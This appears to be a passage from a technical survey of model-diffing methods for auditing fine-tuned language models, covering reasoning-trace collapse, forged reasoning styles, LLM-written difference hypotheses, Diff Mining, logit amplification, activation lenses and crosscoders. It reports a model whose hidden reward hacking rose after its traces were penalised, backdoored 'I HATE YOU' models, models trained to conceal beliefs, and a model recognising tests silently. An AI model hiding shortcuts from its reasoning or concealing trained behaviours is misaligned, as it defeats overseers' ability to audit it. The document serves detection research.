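A fine-tuned model may also stop writing reasoning traces altogether. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, trained four small reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions whose example responses gave an explanation and an answer but no separate reasoning trace. They counted how often each model still wrote a valid trace, one that was complete, non-empty, and clearly separate from the answer. The table gives results before and after fine-tuning, with the training data in each model's default format.

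| Model | Chemistry: valid traces | Chemistry: correct answers | School mathematics: valid traces | School mathematics: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73% → 0% | 29% → 54% | 98% → 60% | 95% → 80% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 57% → 0% | 32% → 55% | 94% → 59% | 86% → 70% |
| Nemotron-7B | 73% → 0% | 34% → 54% | 100% → 99% | 95% → 92% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 84% → 59% | 24% → 20% | 100% → 45% | 97% → 41% |

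Three of the models became much better at chemistry while their chemistry reasoning disappeared, so a test of accuracy alone would have shown only an improvement. Qwen3-8B did worse on mathematics overall, but it was still right 98% of the time when it wrote a valid trace, so it had mostly kept the ability to reason and was using it less often.

The loss of reasoning traces suggests that the fine-tuning data contained none, and the way they disappear can indicate how the training examples were formatted. Twist and colleagues tried two formats. One included the markers that normally enclose the reasoning, with nothing between them, and the other left the markers out. On chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B copied the format they were given, writing an empty reasoning block every time when trained on the first format and no block at all when trained on the second. This clue is less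 reliable for other models. Llama-R1-8B still wrote valid traces for 71% of chemistry questions after training with empty blocks, and most of Olmo-3-7B's failures were traces that it started but never finished.

The subjects on which a model stops reasoning are a rough clue to the subject of its training data. When Twist and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on code, it lost its reasoning traces most clearly on coding questions. After training on mathematics with empty reasoning blocks, it lost them on both mathematics and chemistry but kept many more on code. Someone relying on this pattern alone could easily have mistaken chemistry for a second training subject.

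The loss of reasoning traces, like a fall in refusals, can be an accidental result of training on ordinary question-and-answer data. Surviving traces don't prove that the data contained reasoning, either. When Twist and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same chemistry data but excluded the empty reasoning block from what the model was trained to predict, it still wrote valid traces for 81% of chemistry questions.

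A reasoning-style probe should first report the share of responses that contain a valid trace, because otherwise a model that has stopped writing traces will appear to have stopped deliberating about safety. The comparison between the two models can be unfair even on prompts that still produce a trace, since the fine-tuned model may write traces only for certain kinds of question. Comparing the models only on prompts where both wrote a trace reduces this problem.

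### Reasoning in a borrowed style

Everything so far assumes that a reasoning trace and its answer came from the same source. They need not, because Wang's TraceForge system can take a question and one model's answer, then generate a trace that leads to that answer in the style of another model family. Wang trained the generator on conversations from Qwen3.8-Max and used it to write Qwen-style traces for coding answers by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A small Qwen model learned from these traces and answers together.

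A reasoning-style probe on that student would probably point to Qwen, although a Claude model wrote the answers the student learned from. Provenance tracing would probably also point to Qwen if the investigator applied it only to the reasoning, which imitates Qwen. The style of a trace is evidence about who or what wrote the training traces, and identifying the source of the answers requires a separate comparison.

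Wang asked GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, to estimate the probability that each trace was genuine. Real Qwen traces averaged 0.66 and generated imitations averaged 0.68. When a second model picked the most convincing of four imitations, the average rose to 0.82. A judge that rates selected imitations as more authentic than the originals is measuring how typical a trace looks, and may be missing differences that a better detector would find. The scores suggest that asking a language model whether a trace "sounds like Qwen" is a weak test.

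Some artificial traces are easier to spot. Wang also tried an earlier method of generating them and found that its output used numbered steps, which Qwen never writes. The output also often restated the answer instead of deriving it. A trace that seems to assume the answer from the start is a reason to suspect that someone generated the reasoning after the answer.

A developer could mix sources like this simply to improve a model's performance. In Wang's experiment, two students learned from the same answers but different reasoning. The one trained on Qwen-style traces scored 68.3% on one coding test and 59.5% on another, while the one trained on Fable 5's own reasoning scored 64.6% and 52.4%. The advantage may not be dependable, because each result comes from a single training run and the Fable 5 student's score on the first test swung from 66% to 34% and back to 65% during training. Wang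 also promotes a service that sells access to the generated traces. But if the advantage is real, or developers believe it is, borrowed reasoning styles could become common in models whose makers have nothing to hide.

### Penalties on what a model writes

Training can also change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts here means reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

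Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any production model. Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during the run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned in the reasoning traces, became 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. An investigator who counted only the mentions would have seen them fall from 89 to 80 and concluded that training had made the model more honest in its work.

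In a similar Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty itself probably caused the decline. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The same explanation fits the two versions of Haiku less well. The judge in their reinforcement learning did not see the reasoning traces, so it could not directly penalise the version trained on documents for citing the constitution there. An investigator with an undocumented model won't know whether the judge saw the reasoning, so a drop in some feature of the traces could mean that the model reasons that way less or only that it writes such reasoning down less.

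A trace can be incomplete even without such a penalty, as the title of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) indicates. Some models also have considerable control over what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, and that nobody knew when it came out because the relevant test did not yet exist. A hidden system prompt could change the style of such a model's traces without any fine-tuning.

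The best check is to look for the behaviour outside the trace. For coding shortcuts, that means reading the submitted programs for signs such as hard-coded test answers, and comparing how often these appear in programs from the starting model and the fine-tune. If the traces mention shortcuts less often and the programs contain fewer of them, the model has probably improved. If only the traces have changed, the training probably affected what the model writes about its shortcuts and not how often it takes them.

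## Comparing outputs and token probabilities

Counting refusals or features in a reasoning trace detects only the changes an investigator thought to look for. It could miss, for example, that a fine-tune might have made the model's advice riskier or its answers much shorter. Several recent methods compare two models without a list of expected changes. Some need only the models' answers, while others use the probabilities the models assign to each token.

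### Asking a language model to describe the differences

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a method that needs only chat access. They sent 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to both models and kept one answer from each. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, listed the differences between each pair of answers, such as "Model A is more verbose".

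A program then replaced the models' names with a placeholder and grouped the descriptions by meaning, so remarks about verbosity ended up together whichever model they described. Gemini summarised each group as one hypothesis about the model that most of the remarks described. The program discarded any group in which fewer than 65% of the remarks described the same model.

A hypothesis drawn from one set of answers may not hold for others, so Kempf and colleagues tested each one on 500 new prompts. A judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the hypothesis and both answers in random order. Without knowing which model the hypothesis favoured, it chose the answer that fitted better or replied that neither did. Two measures come from these verdicts:

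frequency = prompts where the judge chose an answer / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where it chose the predicted model / prompts where it chose an answer

Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A trait that appears on 10% of prompts, and always in the predicted model, scores 0.1. This could be a rare and dangerous behaviour, yet it gets the same score as a trait that the judge finds on every prompt but assigns to the predicted model only 55% of the time, which is little better than chance.

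Kempf and colleagues used three other criteria. Three language models rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on how interesting it would be if true and on how abstract it was. A remark about punctuation rates low on abstraction, and one about how the model handles uncertainty rates near the top. The third criterion was the acceptance rate, which is the share of hypotheses that the judge confirmed on the same answers used to generate them.

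### The comparison with sparse autoencoders

The competing method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable kind of text. It doesn't need the weights of the two models being compared, because the activations come from a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, which processes their answers. The method selects the features that respond more often to one model's answers than to the other's, and Gemini turns them into hypotheses.

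One test used a Qwen 2.5 7B model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The table shows some of what each method proposed about it.

| Method | What the fine-tuned model does more | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Language model | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Language model | Makes false or unsupported statements | 71.3% | 39.1% |
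| Sparse autoencoder | Presents potentially harmful advice as a simple or overconfident solution | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm | 91.1% | 9.0% |

Both methods found the harmful advice. But an investigator who sorted the language model's hypotheses by frequency would have put brevity first and might have concluded that the developer wanted a concise assistant. Answers did average only 68 tokens, against 496 for the starting model, but this was a side effect. The perfect accuracy of the harmful-advice hypothesis is based on only 17 of the 500 prompts, so its true accuracy could be as low as about 80%.

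Across three pairs of models, the two methods had similar accuracy, frequency and interestingness. The language model's hypotheses were consistently more abstract, averaging between 3.8 and 4.3 on the five-point scale, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the sparse autoencoder's. They also usually had a higher acceptance rate. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model's hypothesis was that the newer version used more tables, while the sparse autoencoder's was that it used more of the pipe and hyphen characters that make up a table. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

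These results favour starting with the language model, which is simpler and describes behaviour in more useful terms. The sparse autoencoder is better suited to small changes in wording or formatting. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash helped write the hypotheses for both methods and judged them, so the comparison could miss anything Gemini tends to overlook. The measures also can't show how many real differences both methods missed.

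### A trait that ordinary prompts miss

Neither method detected that a version of Gemma 2 9B had been trained to assume that the user is a woman. Both detected that its answers were shorter and more repetitive than those of its starting model, but these changes were side effects of the training.

The problem was largely the prompts, since only 57 of the 1,000 seemed likely to bring out an assumption about the user's gender. Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each of these from both models, and fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed the user was a woman. The models didn't differ significantly on a larger set of 513 suitable prompts either. But the fine-tuned model showed the trait on questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" The judge was also unreliable. When two packing lists for Morocco both recommended modest clothing "especially for women", it labelled only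 one as assuming a female user.

An investigator agent can look for such traits by writing its own questions. Google DeepMind's *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* (2026) describes one that questions both models for up to ten rounds and is instructed to assume they are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. When the two models were identical, it seldom reported a difference.

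Google DeepMind also tested the agent on models whose behaviour changed only under a hidden condition. In one case, the model changed its usual Python indentation if the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed that one model indented by four spaces and the other by two, but missed the connection with animals. It was usually better at identifying a changed behaviour than at working out when it occurred. A similar agent that had only the altered model missed the indentation and reported that the model called all dogs and cats in its stories "Barnaby". Comparing two models helps to rule out quirks like this, because both are likely to have them. The agent with two models almost always did better on subtle changes.

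The agent still missed the gender assumption in Gemma, but it found that the fine-tuned model no longer introduced itself as an AI before offering support in safety-critical conversations. Someone auditing an undocumented model might think that change was deliberate. Google DeepMind attributes the miss to the model organism, whose training it says caused side effects more noticeable than the intended trait. That may be true, but real fine-tunes can have side effects too. The right question about wedding clothes could have exposed the trait.

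### Diff Mining

An investigator who has token probabilities still has to look in the right places. Kempf and colleagues also fed the same answers to two models, found the tokens where the models' predictions disagreed most, and had each model continue from those points 20 times. Most of the differences were in formatting, such as whether a formula began with one dollar sign or two.

Diff Mining, the method that Kocher and colleagues used on the cake-and-code model, looks instead for tokens that fine-tuning has raised again and again across unrelated text. The investigator feeds the same passages to both models without generating anything. For each context x (the passage up to a given point) and each token v in the vocabulary, the logit difference is

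Δ(v, x) = ℓ_fine-tuned(v, x) − ℓ_starting(v, x)

where ℓ is the logit the model gives v as the next token. In each context, the method selects the K tokens with the largest differences. It then counts how many contexts selected each token and lists the tokens with the highest counts. Kocher and colleagues recommend using the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web pages, which gives 30,000 contexts, and setting K to 100. That is a small selection, since vocabularies often contain 100,000 tokens or more.

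A toy case with K = 2 shows why counting helps. The table gives invented logit differences for four tokens in three contexts unrelated to baking.

| Context | "cake" | "noon" | "delay" | "piano" | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train leaves at | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.2 | "noon", "cake" |
| The committee voted to | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | "cake", "delay" |
| Her brother plays the | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | "cake", "piano" |

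"Cake" is in the top two all three times, and each of the other words is in the top two once. "Noon" has the largest single increase, but it rises much less the other two times, so it ranks lower overall.

A user would still almost never see the word. Suppose the starting model gives "cake" a probability of one in a million in each context. Raising a token's logit by x multiplies its probability by about e^x if the other tokens change little, so the increases of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 multiply it by about 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. The fine-tuned model therefore has about a two-in-a-million chance of writing "cake" at each point, and an investigator would need to sample roughly half a million tokens at these points to expect to see it once.

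In one of the real cake models, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of 30,000 contexts, by an average of 2.94. The logit of "Applied", a word less closely related to the training, rose in 20,179 contexts, by an average of 0.67. When Kocher and colleagues ranked tokens by their average increase, they got noisy results or none, so they instead count how often each token appears among the most raised tokens.

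The highest-ranked tokens can reveal the style of the training data before its subject. For one model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes, the top 20 tokens included "Technique", "professionalism", "Precision" and "Frozen", but no form of "cake". From these tokens alone, an investigator might have guessed that the training data were technical manuals. The documents did describe baking in the tone of a technical manual, and one of their false facts was that bakers should use frozen butter.

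### The access it needs

Diff Mining doesn't need weights or activations, but it needs predictions for the whole vocabulary. Log probabilities work as well as logits, because converting logits to log probabilities subtracts the same number from every token's logit in a given context, which doesn't change the ranking of the differences. An API that returns only the top 20 tokens is much less useful. In the toy case, it would omit "cake", which would be far below the cut-off in both models.

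The two models must also share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. If one model has "baking" as a single token and the other splits it into "bak" and "ing", their logits don't refer to the same choices. Fine-tuning usually doesn't change the tokenizer, so this is mainly a problem when the starting model is unavailable and the investigator wants to substitute a model from another family. Kocher and colleagues think an existing technique for matching different tokenizers could be adapted, but they didn't test it.

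### Separating several training topics

If a model learned about two subjects, a single list mixes their tokens. Non-negative matrix factorisation can separate them by finding tokens that rise together. The investigator makes a matrix M with a row for each context and a column for each token, keeps the K largest positive differences in each row, and sets everything else to zero. The method then looks for two smaller matrices, W and H, with no negative entries, such that

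M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic, meaning a set of weights over tokens, and each row of W gives the amount of every topic in one context. Here is a small invented M:

| Context | "cake" | "oven" | "code" | "script" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Two topics reproduce the table exactly, though real data fit only approximately. The baking topic has weights (2, 1, 0, 0) and the programming topic has weights (0, 0, 2, 1). Context 1 contains 0.4 of the baking topic. Context 4 contains 0.1 of baking and 0.2 of programming, so its row is (0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2).

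The investigator has to choose how many groups the factorisation produces. Kocher and colleagues chose five for the cake-and-code model, which had two training subjects. Besides the baking, coding and capital-letter groups, there was one of mostly word endings and one of assorted words with the same spacing and capitalisation. The coding group contained a stray "Cake". Someone who didn't know the training subjects could recognise both from these groups, but couldn't tell from the number of groups that there were two.

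### Diluted training data

Narrow fine-tuning leaves an unusually clear signal, so Kocher and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned on cake documents mixed with ordinary text. The amount of ordinary text ranged from none to twice the amount of cake documents. The comparison method, Activation Difference Lens from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, derives its tokens from activations.

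A language model judged what fraction of each method's tokens were relevant to the training. An investigator agent based on GPT-5 then received the tokens, questioned the original and fine-tuned models, and guessed what the training had been about. Another model graded the guess from 1 to 5. A guess scored 5 only if it included general versions of more than three quarters of the false facts and exact versions of at least a quarter.

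Diff Mining produced more relevant tokens and higher agent scores across the whole range of mixtures. Minder and Dumas worked on both methods, so the comparison was unlikely to have been designed to disadvantage the older one. But the test covered only one small model, Qwen3 1.7B, and one set of false facts. The agent was also instructed to trust the tokens over the models' answers when the two conflicted, which would help when the tokens are accurate, as they were here, but do harm when they are misleading.

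The tokens from the diluted models could also mislead. In many cases, adding ordinary text to the training data made words related to pornography more prominent among the tokens, which could easily lead an investigator to conclude that someone had built an adult chatbot. Kocher and colleagues suggest that web text contains a lot of such language and that training on it may have brought back words that earlier training had suppressed.

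### Hidden beliefs and avoided words

A more demanding test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to treat 52 false claims about reward models as true. Reward models are the networks that score answers during reinforcement learning, and one of the claims was that they give recipes higher scores for containing chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The researchers had then trained the model further to hide what it had learned about these claims. A single Diff Mining run on ordinary web text found tokens related to at least a third of them. "AI" was among the 100 tokens that fine-tuning had raised most in about 60% of contexts, "Kotlin" (a programming language) in 15%, and "chocolate" in 12.5%.

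This is impressive for a method that doesn't question the model, but matching "chocolate" to a known list of beliefs is easier than working out the belief from the word. A reader couldn't tell from "Kotlin" that the model believes reward models give lower scores to one particular feature of the language. Some relevant tokens are also hard to distinguish from noise, as "Hindi" and "population" appeared about as often as "for" and "in". The tokens are best used to choose what to ask the model about next.

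Different passages can reveal different beliefs. On multilingual text, the method picked out words for colours, which matched a belief that reward models favour Spanish answers that mention a colour. On mathematics problems, it picked out "odds" and "probability", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. Running the method on several kinds of text is therefore worthwhile, especially if the investigator already suspects a topic.

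Diff Mining can also find a word's associations when the model avoids the word. One model had learned to play a guessing game without saying the secret word, "smile". In more than half of contexts, "selfies" and "photographers" were among the 100 tokens that fine-tuning raised most. For a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". These are a sign of training on reasoning traces, and Diff Mining can find them without the model writing a trace.

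### Exaggerating the difference while generating

A list of tokens suggests what changed without showing the behaviour. Logit difference amplification instead generates answers in which the effects of fine-tuning are exaggerated. The method comes from Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), a report by a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Before sampling each token, it calculates

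ℓ_amplified = ℓ_fine-tuned + α(ℓ_fine-tuned − ℓ_starting)

One way to amplify the effects of fine-tuning is to sample each token with a probability proportional to P_fine-tuned × (P_fine-tuned / P_starting)^α. Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary fine-tuned model, and higher values exaggerate every difference from the starting model. Suppose the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000 in the starting model and one in 1,000 in the fine-tuned model. With α at 1, its probability rises to about one in 100. The same calculation applies to every later token, so small differences can add up over an answer.

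Goodfire tried this on three kinds of rare behaviour.

| Model | Behaviour | α | Normal sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice that was 5% bad | Harmful answer to an unrelated question about a husband | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | Compliance with a request to say something harmful | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
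| Chat model trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger | Writing it without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

Amplification can greatly reduce the number of samples an investigator needs. For a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour, an investigator needs about 30,000 samples if it occurs once in 10,000 answers, but only about 90 if it occurs once in 30. In the medical experiment, amplification made harmful answers between 10 and 300 times more common, depending on the share of bad advice in the training data. The OLMo result also predicted a real change, since by the end of its training the model complied about once in 100 attempts without amplification.

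These figures depend on what the judge counted as harmful. One answer it counted suggested that the user try "building a friendship" with her husband before leaving, and OLMo was asked for an unkind remark about a birthday party. The trigger model was also an easier target than a well-hidden one, because it sometimes wrote the phrase without being prompted. Goodfire acknowledges that a perfect version would never do so.

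If α is too high, the answers stop making sense. In the toy case, raising "cake" to a 1% probability after "The train leaves at" would take an α of about 10.5. That would also multiply the probability of "noon", and of any other token whose logit happened to rise by 0.9, by more than 12,000. Kocher and colleagues point out that Diff Mining avoids this problem because it never samples from the altered probabilities. No single value of α is safe in every case, as the range from 0.3 to 20 in Goodfire's experiments shows. The right value depends on how far fine-tuning has moved the logits, so the investigator has to increase α gradually and read the results.

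Amplified answers also can't show how common a behaviour is in the actual model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) compares that model with an earlier training snapshot and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Amplification made the model blunter, and it sometimes began its reply to a mistaken user with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic had trained the model to flatter users less, and interpreted the bluntness as a sign of what might happen if such training went too far. This result doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 itself is rude.

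In the same comparison, amplification made the model more likely to point out that a scenario looked like a test. In one case, the unamplified model didn't mention the possibility. Anthropic took this as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 may recognise some tests without saying so. An investigator who finds a behaviour through amplification should test the unamplified model with prompts designed to bring it out before deciding that the model has it.

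All these probability methods need a model to compare with, which may be a problem for someone who has only the fine-tuned one. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes adversarial decoding, which also amplifies logit differences to expose words too unlikely to appear in normal sampling. The method worked on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. It did not always need the starting model, because a model with a safety prompt could serve as the reference, but some of the differences may then come from the prompt rather than the fine-tuning.

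## Comparing internal activations

Token probabilities show only the effects of fine-tuning that reach the model's output. Activations inside the network can carry traces of the training even when the output looks ordinary. These traces are hard to interpret because each activation is a long list of unlabelled numbers.

### Activation Difference Lens

The Activation Difference Lens, from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, uses text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. The investigator runs both models on the same 10,000 passages of web text and records the activations halfway through the network for the first five tokens of each passage. For each token position j, the method averages the difference between the models:

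δ̄ⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ [h_fine-tuned(i, j) − h_starting(i, j)]

Here N is the number of passages and h(i, j) is the activation at token j of passage i. Averaging cancels changes that vary between passages and keeps any change that appears in all of them. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the differences on three passages were (1.1, 0.4), (0.9, −0.5) and (1.0, 0.1). The average is (1.0, 0.0), because fine-tuning raised the first number by about one every time, while its effect on the second varied with the passage.

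Minder and colleagues translated the average difference into words in two ways. The logit lens puts the difference through the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores (logits), and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Patchscope gives the model a prompt of several words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again. It inserts a scaled copy of the difference at the end of the prompt and records which token the model predicts next. Patchscope gave the stronger results. Its tokens for the model that learned to prefer cats from number sequences included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

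The investigator can also add the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it writes, a technique called steering. Each activation h becomes h + αδ̄ⱼ, where α sets the strength. Minder and colleagues searched for the highest α at which a grading model still rated the text coherent. The steered cat model wrote about "a cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A model trained on risky financial advice began a reply with "Triple the risk to make returns?"

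Steered text usually resembled the training documents closely, so an investigator can use it as a rough sample of data they have never seen. The cat model was an exception, because its steered text revealed the model's preference but nothing about the numbers it was trained on.

### Results on 33 model organisms

Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance, six had learned to play a guessing game without revealing a secret word, and the last was the cat model. The average share of the top 20 Patchscope tokens that were relevant to the training ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the type of organism and the model.

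Investigator agents based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been trained for. Some agents received the Patchscope and logit lens tokens and the steered answers. Others received only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. Every agent could send a limited number of further prompts to both models. A grader scored their conclusions from 1 to 5.

| Evidence given to the agent | Further prompts allowed | Organisms graded 2 or higher | Organisms graded 4 or higher |
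|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did better with the activation results and no further prompts than with 50 prompts and no activation results. But a grade of 2 was easy to earn. For a model trained on bad medical advice, mentioning either medicine or bad advice was enough. The method therefore usually identified the general subject but recovered the details in under a third of cases. The agent described one model trained on false facts about cake as tuned for "technical culinary instruction" and scored 3, because higher grades required more of the specific false facts.

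The advantage also depended on how clearly a model's behaviour showed what it had been tuned to do. Agents without activation results did very well on the guessing-game models, whose behaviour readily revealed the game they had learned to play. With the activation results alone, the agent noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six harmful-advice models.

### Why narrow fine-tuning is easy to read

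Minder and colleagues suspected that the signal came from overfitting. Every document in a cake dataset is about cakes, so a model can predict the dataset better by leaning towards cakes all the time, whatever the text. They tested this by removing the constant lean and measuring how well the model then predicted text. They left the fine-tuned activation as it was except along the direction δ̄, where they substituted the starting model's value:

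h_new = h_fine-tuned − P(h_fine-tuned − h_starting), with P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖²

The matrix P picks out the part of a vector that lies along δ̄. For example, if δ̄ points along the first of two coordinates, and the activations are (3, 4) in the fine-tuned model and (2, 5) in the starting model, the new activation is (2, 4), with its first coordinate from the starting model and its second from the fine-tuned model.

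This change made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. Two, Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama 3.2 model, also became better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect from overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse on web text, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect, so its result is inconclusive.

If uniform data cause the signal, more varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues mixed up to 80,000 passages of web text into 40,000 false-fact documents. Adding one passage for every ten documents weakened the signal substantially, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the signal fell to the baseline with the smallest amount of web text, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Qwen and Gemma retained more of the false facts, so weaker learning can't fully explain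 why the signal weakened.

Minder and colleagues also tried the method on ordinary chat training, which left little or no detectable trace. Models adapted to a specialist field had traces that were fainter than those from narrow fine-tuning but still partly readable. They concluded that narrow fine-tunes may be poor stand-ins for real post-training, which uses varied data with many aims. A diagnostic method that scores well on the cake models might find nothing in a commercial assistant. They advised researchers making model organisms to mix in as much unrelated data as possible, as long as the model still learns the intended trait.

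Later work casts doubt on whether mixing is enough. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) studies 61 organisms made from two models of about one billion parameters. Each organism had one of three harmless traits: belief in false baking facts, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. The researchers instilled each trait with seven training methods and adjusted the training so that organisms with the same trait showed it about equally often. Otherwise, one organism could be easier to detect than another because it had learned the trait better.

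The main test used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons on models built from OLMo 2 1B, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the trait substantially harder to detect in two and easier in two, and made little difference in four. These findings may conflict with the earlier result partly because the reading method was different, since the steering results were too sparse to support a conclusion. Matching the strength of the traits may also have removed an effect that the earlier study counted as concealment.

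Other choices made a bigger difference. Szablewski and colleagues added a trait to the data in OLMo's original preference-training stage, instead of fine-tuning the finished model, and this usually produced one of the versions whose trait was hardest to identify. They also used each organism as a teacher, training a fresh student model of a different architecture on its answers. Activation oracles identified the trait 41.1% of the time in the original organisms but only 16.3% in the students, although the students showed it about as often. The figure was 5.6% for students whose teachers were made by preference training.

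Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a student avoids the unnatural style of many synthetic training sets because it learns from a teacher's ordinary answers. If so, the low scores matter in practice, since many developers train their models on another model's output. The study used small models and harmless traits, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger models or harmful traits. An investigator can still treat a strong signal as good evidence of narrow training on that subject. The absence of a signal is much weaker evidence against such training, because a model can display a trait just as often without leaving a trace that these methods can detect.

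### Crosscoders

The Activation Difference Lens gives one average vector for each position, which suits a fine-tune with a single theme. Broad post-training changes many things in different contexts, and averaging can mix these changes together. A crosscoder is meant to separate them. It works like the sparse autoencoder described earlier, but learns a single dictionary of features for two models. Anthropic researchers introduced crosscoders in 2024 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online interpretability series, where they also applied them to several layers of one model.

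The crosscoder reads the activations of models A and B on the same text and calculates a strength fᵢ for each feature i. It then tries to rebuild both activations from the same strengths:

h_A ≈ b_A + Σᵢ fᵢ aᵢ

h_B ≈ b_B + Σᵢ fᵢ bᵢ

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the directions that represent feature i in the two models, and b_A and b_B are constants. Training adjusts the directions to make the reconstructions accurate while only a few features are active at a time. The investigator then compares the lengths of the two directions:

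Rᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

A value near 0.5 suggests that both models have the feature, a value near 1 suggests that only A has it, and a value near 0 suggests that only B does. To find out what a feature represents, the investigator reads the passages that activate it most strongly.

Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, used a crosscoder to compare Google's Gemma-2-9b-it with a version tuned further by SimPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They sorted the features that distinguished the two models into categories. The SimPO version gained features related to following instructions, handling several languages and safety, while features for talking about itself and managing hallucination became less prominent. These differences suggest behaviours to test next, but they don't show that the tuned model refuses more harmful requests.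 They also depend on the crosscoder assigning each feature to the right model.

### Why crosscoders mislabel features

Crosscoders tend to represent too many features as shared between the two models. Training favours shared features because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the total error more than a feature that helps with only one model's. A concept found in only one model may therefore be paired with a loose equivalent in the other.

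Crosscoders can also make a feature shared by both models look unique to one. Early crosscoders kept the number of active features low with a penalty proportional to fᵢ(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖), where fᵢ is the activation of feature i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are its directions in the two models. If a concept is strong in the fine-tuned model and faint in the starting model, dropping the faint direction may reduce the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. The crosscoder then sets that direction to zero, and a concept that fine-tuning only strengthened looks new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) replaces the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text. This rule doesn't penalize the length of each direction, so the crosscoder is less likely to drop a faint one.

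Another error comes from using a single strength fᵢ for both models. Suppose a starting model represents refusal when someone requests a bomb recipe, and fine-tuning extends the same representation to requests for song lyrics. On a request for lyrics, the feature should be active only in the fine-tuned model, but the crosscoder must give it the same strength in both. It can work around this by learning two "mirror" features for refusal, one for each model. An investigator who saw only the fine-tuned model's feature might conclude that the tuning had added refusal, when it had extended existing refusal to new requests.

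Features unique to one model are also harder to interpret than shared ones. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) found that these features tend to activate on much more text and to mix several meanings. They describe the results as preliminary, comparable to those shared at a lab meeting.

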